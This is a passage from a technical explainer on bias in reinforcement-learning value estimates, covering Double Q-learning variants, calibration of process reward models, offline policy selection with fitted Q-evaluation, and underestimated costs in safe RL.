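| Compromise, K = 6 | 8.12 | −0.62 | 8.74 |

With 80 actions, the compromise is almost exactly right. But its error changes more between 40 and 80 actions than Q-learning's does. If a task contained both kinds of state, this setting would have a much smaller average bias than Q-learning and a more uneven one. The best K rises with the number of actions, so no single value would suit both states. (The experiment tested each number of actions separately, so it doesn't show what would happen to a policy in such a task.)

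In deep networks, separate estimates rarely have independent errors. Lower bias still doesn't guarantee a better policy, as the comparison of REDQ with AVG showed for simulated robots. In the Atari tests from *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*, taking the lower of two estimates hardly improved on Double DQN. The same method did significantly better in most games with the floor under the target.

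*Adaptive* corrections are meant to avoid unevenness by varying with the state and action. Döring and colleagues propose ADDQ, which uses networks that predict a distribution of possible returns for each action. For each update, ADDQ compares the variance of an action's distribution with the average variance over all actions in the same state.

ADDQ relies more on the Double Q-learning target when the relative variance is high, and more on the ordinary target when it is low. Suppose the network used to choose the next action estimates that action's value at 6, and the second network estimates it at 4. If the relative variance is above 1.25, ADDQ gives the first estimate a weight of 0.25, and the next-state value in the target is 4.5. If the relative variance is below 0.75, the weight is 0.75 and the next-state value is 5.5. Between these thresholds, the next-state value is 5.

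On ten Atari games, ADDQ was more stable than either of the methods it combines and scored higher on several measures. It also beat both on simulated robot tasks, but taking the lower of two estimates worked far better there. Döring and colleagues had expected this result because overestimation is more severe in those tasks.

The theory behind ADDQ covers random rewards, where a wider spread of returns means a larger bias. In a deterministic game, a network could predict a narrow range of returns and still be badly wrong. ADDQ's Atari results suggest that the variance of the predicted returns is a useful signal there too, but they don't show that it identifies the states with the largest errors.

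### Removing the correction from a stronger agent

In *Rainbow*, Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2018) combined six improvements to DQN in one agent and then removed them one at a time. Removing Double Q-learning made little difference to the median score over 57 games, though scores rose in some games and fell in others. Removing multi-step targets or prioritized sampling hurt performance much more.

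There was little overestimation left to correct, so this result is weak evidence that overestimation hardly matters in a stronger agent. Rainbow predicts a distribution of returns limited to values between −10 and 10. Hessel and colleagues found that the actual discounted returns, computed from clipped rewards, were often above 10, so the agent without Double Q-learning underestimated them. They suggest that the limit counteracts the upward bias, and that Double Q-learning may matter more with a wider range.

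Prioritized sampling is another case in which lower stability does not always mean worse performance. In the 2018 study of the deadly triad, it made soft divergence more common, and heavy prioritization was associated with lower scores. But a more moderate version was one of the two most valuable components in Rainbow.

### Other reasons for poor learning

An agent can also learn badly because it *overfits*, meaning its network fits the records in memory closely but generalizes poorly to other states. More updates per step of play increase this risk because the network trains on each record more often. They also give overestimates more chances to spread, so it is easy to confuse overfitting with overestimation as the cause of poor learning.

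Deep Double Q-learning normally updates both of its functions every eight steps, while Double DQN updates its one function every four. When Nagarajan and colleagues doubled Deep Double Q-learning's updates on 11 games, its scores fell, but it still overestimated less than Double DQN. So its lower bias doesn't come only from making fewer updates. They suggest that the extra updates lowered scores by increasing overfitting and by changing the policy so often that the replay memory filled with data from many different policies.

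They also halved the number of updates in Double DQN on all 57 games. Its scores stayed about the same and remained below those of Deep Double Q-learning, so fewer updates alone can't explain the new method's advantage.

A network can also gradually lose its ability to learn from new data. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that agents overfit to their earliest experience and then learn poorly from later experience. Periodically resetting part of the network to random weights while keeping the replay memory improved performance, so the data in memory was evidently good enough to learn from. But a reset also erases inflated estimates, so this result alone doesn't show whether resetting helped by restoring the ability to learn or by reducing overestimation.

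In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) found greatly inflated action values in the early stages of such failures. They linked the inflation to overestimates for actions the agent hadn't tried, which the optimizer's momentum then amplified. A simple normalization inside the network allowed the agents to keep learning without resets, so part of what looked like overfitting to early data was a problem with the values. These agents controlled simulated bodies and made far more updates per step of experience than DQN does, so exploding values may be a less common cause of failure in DQN.

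## Which uses of a value estimate the evidence supports

If an agent's value estimates are all 5 too high, it still chooses the right actions, but anyone who plans around its predicted return will get less than they expected. A check that suits one use of the estimates can therefore miss errors that matter for another.

| Use | Error that matters | Check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an action within a state | Differences between the actions' errors, relative to the action gap | Try every action from the same saved state |
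| Comparing states | Differences between the states' errors | Compare estimates with returns state by state |
| Forecasting the return | Average bias, plus its spread for single forecasts | Run fresh episodes with the same policy |
| Choosing between trained policies | Differences between the policies' errors | Run the leading candidates |
| Allowing an action only above a threshold | The errors of the options that pass | Run fresh trials of those options |

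### Choosing an action within a state

A high score is direct evidence of good choices, at least from the positions where the test began, but it doesn't show that the value estimates are accurate. Wagenbach and Sabatelli's CartPole agent played well despite its hugely inflated estimates. The ranking test in *VinePPO* showed that estimates can look accurate overall without guaranteeing good choices.

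### Comparing states

When a program chooses which of two unfinished solutions to continue, it compares values from different states, so an error shared by all the actions in one state no longer cancels out.

Many reward models for language models have this weakness because they learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score for one prompt would not change any of those comparisons. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) points out that such scores are meaningful only within one prompt. It argues for calibrated rewards, where about 80% of the answers that score 0.8 are correct, because these also allow comparisons across prompts.

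PPO, the training algorithm that *VinePPO* examines, can depend on comparisons between successive states. The state is the text so far, and an action adds a token (a word or part of one). In its simplest form, PPO makes an action more likely if the predicted value rises after it, and less likely if the value falls. Suppose an action raises the true chance of a correct answer from 0.50 to 0.52, but the network predicts 0.54 before the action and 0.48 after it. Both predictions are within 0.05 of the truth, yet PPO would make this helpful action less likely.

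Errors of this size matter because most steps barely change the chance of success. *VinePPO* counted a prediction as correct if it fell within 0.05 of the true value. The network's accuracy started low and rose to about 65% during training. It often rated hopeless partial solutions as promising, and its errors grew towards the end of a solution. The paper suggests that the network can rely on memorization for early steps, which resemble the training data, but that later steps are more varied.

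PPO's targets contain no maximum, so these errors have a different origin from those of Q-learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the network's output as a baseline for judging outcomes, so the network doesn't choose actions. The harm from its errors depends on PPO's settings. *TPPO* gives a setting in which PPO, when the only reward comes at the end, compares that reward directly with the value of the current state. An error in that value shifts the result equally for every possible next token, which makes the updates noisier but doesn't favour any token. In settings that also use the next state's value, errors can favour some tokens over others.

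More accurate values did improve training. *VinePPO* replaced the network's predictions with the average result of nine sampled completions. A model with 7 billion parameters then matched PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer updates, and one with 1.1 billion needed 9 times fewer. Because PPO's other settings stayed the same, this is cleaner evidence that accurate values help than most of the Atari comparisons provide.

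### Forecasting the return

A *process reward model* scores the steps of a language model's solution, and users often read its score as the chance that the solution will end correctly. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested this interpretation by completing partial solutions many times and counting the correct results. Most of the errors were overestimates. The average gap between predicted and observed success rates ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 across language models on MATH500, a standard set of problems, and from 0.24 to 0.51 on harder competition problems.

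The cause is missing information, not a maximum over actions. The chance of success depends partly on which language model will finish the solution, and the reward model doesn't receive that information. The reward model's scores were most inflated for weak models and unfamiliar problems.

To test what such errors cost, Park and colleagues used the predictions to decide how many solutions to sample for each question. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a 99% chance of at least one success takes

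$$n = \frac{\log 0.01}{\log(1-p)}$$

attempts, rounded up. A question with $p$ = 0.3 needs 13 attempts, but a reward model that predicts 0.9 would ask for only 2. In every case the original reward model then picked the best answer from the sample. The table gives the accuracy on MATH500 for three of the six language models.

| Language model | One attempt | Always 64 attempts | Number set by original scores | Number set by calibrated scores |
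|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 46.7% | 62.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% |

The original scores ranked answers well enough to double the smallest model's accuracy when it always made 64 attempts. They were useless as forecasts, because using them to set the number of attempts nearly always resulted in just one. The calibrated scores kept most of the gain with 23% to 64% of the attempts. Part of their advantage comes from caution, since Park and colleagues deliberately used a low estimate, which the true chance of success should exceed nine times out of ten.

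Standard corrections that shift or rescale all the scores in the same way worked when nearly every score was too high, as with the weakest models, but typically failed on the competition problems. The paper's own method did better because it adjusts each prediction to the question and the stage of the solution.

### Choosing between trained policies

Someone who has trained many policies from a fixed dataset may want to deploy the one with the highest estimated value. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) tested this way of choosing on several simulated control tasks, with 256 policies for each. They trained the policies using three algorithms with many different settings. Behaviour cloning imitates the recorded actions. CRR also imitates them, but gives more weight to those with high estimated values. D4PG adjusts the policy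 to maximize the estimated value, with nothing to keep it close to the data.

One study compared each policy's estimated value at the start of an episode with the return it achieved over 100 episodes. The policies' own value networks overestimated returns on every task, most for D4PG and least for behaviour cloning. On the simulated humanoid tasks, D4PG's policies ranked best by estimated value but were actually the worst.

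Paine and colleagues then used fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which bootstraps but keeps the policy fixed, to train a new value network for each finished policy. This greatly reduced the overestimation and improved the ranking. For the two imitating algorithms, the rank correlation between estimated and achieved values was above 0.9 on most tasks (1 is a perfect ranking). *DT²* (2026) also uses FQE to rank policies, on the grounds that biased values can still put policies in the right order.

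According to *Doubly Optimal Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), fitted Q evaluation (FQE) isn't prone to overestimation because it takes no maximum and doesn't change the policy. But FQE considerably overestimated the values of D4PG policies on the humanoid tasks and ranked those policies poorly. The policies had already learned to choose actions that D4PG's value network overrated. FQE's network learned from the same data, so it probably had to extrapolate values for many of the same actions missing from that data.

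(Paine and colleagues also noticed that better policies overestimated less, and took this as a reason to reduce overestimation. Part of that pattern is arithmetic. If two policies both have an estimate of 10 and earn 8 and 3, the better one necessarily has the smaller overestimate.)

Newer results are less encouraging. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, trained 90 policies on two Atari datasets with conservative Q-learning, and found that FQE ranked them poorly. They also prove that, in the worst case, picking the best policy takes as much data as estimating a policy's value. This is because a method that reliably picks the better of two policies can also be used to estimate the value of any policy π. We add a first move to the game, a choice between a fixed reward $r$ and the start of the original game,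 then use the method to compare taking $r$ with playing π. The result shows whether π is worth more than $r$, and repeating this with other values of $r$ narrows the value down as closely as we like. Without further assumptions, the number of recorded episodes needed grows like $A^{H-1}$ for $A$ actions and $H$ steps, which is about 200 billion for 18 actions and 10 steps.

Real datasets are rarely that unhelpful, but their coverage matters a lot. In an experiment in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, FQE had a rank correlation of −0.04 on data from a single policy that tried every action at random. The best candidate spent 75% of its time in states at or beyond the edge of that data. FQE undervalued this candidate by 0.23, while the candidates' true values spanned only 0.34. On data from a mixture of past policies, its error for the best candidate fell to 0.03 and the rank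 correlation rose to 0.70. Trying every action evidently isn't enough if the data miss the states a better policy would reach.

A respectable success rate can also mean little if the test is poorly chosen. *JUBILEE* (2026), a benchmark for debt collection, tests whether an estimator can identify the best of three policies. A "doubly robust" estimator, which combines learned values with reweighted records, chose correctly in 106 of 165 runs, about twice as often as guessing would. But the same policy was best in every run, so always choosing that policy would have been correct every time.

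### Checking candidates without running them

Checking estimates against held-out records seems easier than running the policies, but the records don't contain the returns that those policies would have earned. The *temporal-difference (TD) error*, the difference between an estimate and its one-step target, can be used instead. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) explains why choosing the candidate with the smallest squared TD error can be a mistake when transitions are random.

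Wrong value estimates can have a lower mean squared TD error than correct ones. Suppose state S leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0, with no discounting, so the correct estimate for S is 5. With correct estimates, the later states have no TD error, but S always has an error of size 5, or 25 when squared. If half the records come from S, the mean squared TD error is 12.5. If we keep the estimate for S but change the later estimates from 10 and 0 to 7.5 and 2.5, every TD error has size 2.5 and the mean square falls to 6.25.

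Van der Laan and colleagues instead multiply each TD error by the difference between two candidates' estimates and average the products. If the estimates are correct, the TD errors in each state average zero, so the products should too. In the example, the average is 0 for the correct estimates and about 3.1 for the wrong ones. The full method also subtracts a penalty, which is equal for these two candidates. In a deterministic game with a greedy policy, the problem of random transitions disappears, but a small one-step error can still accompany a large value error. TD error also doesn't measure how good the policy is, because accurate estimates of a terrible policy have a low TD error too.

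Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) has its own settings, which researchers usually tune by running policies in the real environment. In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) object to this and to the lack of any warning when the data are insufficient. Their method trains several models of the environment on the data and simulates the policy in them. The median simulated return is the forecast, and the spread of the returns indicates how far to trust it. On simulated robots, the method's average error was less than a quarter of FQE's.

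In *Depth or Description?* (2026), which studies policies for deciding what information to collect next, picking the highest fitted value worked in 107 of 108 cases when the candidates suited the data source. On panel data, the same rule twice picked a policy fitted to a different family of data. Those policies scored 14.0% and 16.2%, while the best candidates scored 54.1% and 39.2%. Replaying the candidates on held-out records avoided such failures and came within 2.8 points of the best choice. Subtracting an error bound from each value was less useful because, with only 111 held-out records, the bound was between 6.0 and 7.2 for every candidate, while the values were on a scale from 0 to 1.

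### Passing a threshold

Suppose a program may use an option only if its estimated chance of success is at least 0.90. It has ten options, each with a true chance of 0.80, so none should pass. The errors in the estimates are independent and uniformly distributed between −0.15 and 0.15. By Thrun and Schwartz's formula, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of 0.15 × 9/11 = 0.12. The highest estimate is therefore 0.92 on average, and the option with that estimate will usually pass.

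A single candidate has a one in six chance of passing, because its error must be at least 0.10. With ten candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (5/6)¹⁰ = 84%. The average bias over all ten is zero, so a test of average bias would not detect a problem. But every candidate that passes has an estimate between 0.90 and 0.95, and the average bias among these is 0.125.

A higher bar can allow for this, but it also rejects more good options. To limit the chance of a wrong pass to 5%, the bar has to be about 0.935 for one candidate and 0.948 for ten. An option that truly succeeds 90% of the time would then miss the bar about two times in three.

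It is better to test the chosen candidate again in new trials, because any results that influenced the choice include the lucky errors that favored it. An option that succeeds 80% of the time has less than a 1% chance of succeeding 90 or more times in 100 new trials.

### When the estimate is a risk

Some agents learn a second value function for *cost*, such as damage or collisions, and must keep the expected cost below a limit. For these agents, the dangerous error is underestimating cost. Suppose ten actions each have a true cost of 0.20, the limit is 0.10, and the errors are as before. The lowest estimate then averages 0.08, which is below the limit.

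Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that underestimation of cost is maximization bias with the sign reversed. When an agent exceeds its cost limit, the algorithm changes the policy to lower the estimated cost, which favours actions whose cost it underestimates. They tested two standard algorithms, CPO and PID Lagrangian, by comparing cost estimates with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Both consistently underestimated the cost during training in several environments. An agent that acts on such an estimate may well discover the error, but only by causing the harm the limit was meant to prevent.

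Gao and colleagues' remedy stores the unsafe states the agent has visited and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. The extra cost shrinks if the estimates become too high. The remedy significantly reduced violations while returns stayed comparable. However, a penalty near known dangers would make an agent more careful even if its cost estimates were already accurate, so the experiment doesn't show how many violations the underestimation caused. The memory also can't help with dangers the agent hasn't met.

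*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) trains several cost networks on the recorded data and compares an upper confidence bound on the cost with the limit, instead of using their plain estimate. This rules out some safe policies, and it can still accept unsafe ones because networks trained on the same incomplete data may make the same mistake.

### What to report with an estimate

Anyone who publishes a value estimate should name the policy it describes, including any random actions, and the states it covers. They should also give the average bias and its spread, measured in fresh episodes that the same policy plays after all tuning and selection are finished. For an imaginary Atari agent, the report might look like this:

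| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Policy | Final network, greedy with 0.1% random actions |
| States | 400 positions from human play, one episode from each |
| Mean estimate and mean return | 6.0 and 5.0 (clipped rewards, γ = 0.99) |
| Average bias | 1.0, with a standard error of 0.1 |
| Standard deviation of the bias | 2.0 |

A reader could subtract 1.0 from the agent's average forecast for similar positions, but a forecast for a single position would typically still be off by about 2. To rely on the agent's choices, the reader would also need to know how often the top-ranked action had the highest return, and how much return was lost when it didn't. To use a threshold to select options, the reader would need to know the average bias of the options that passed it.
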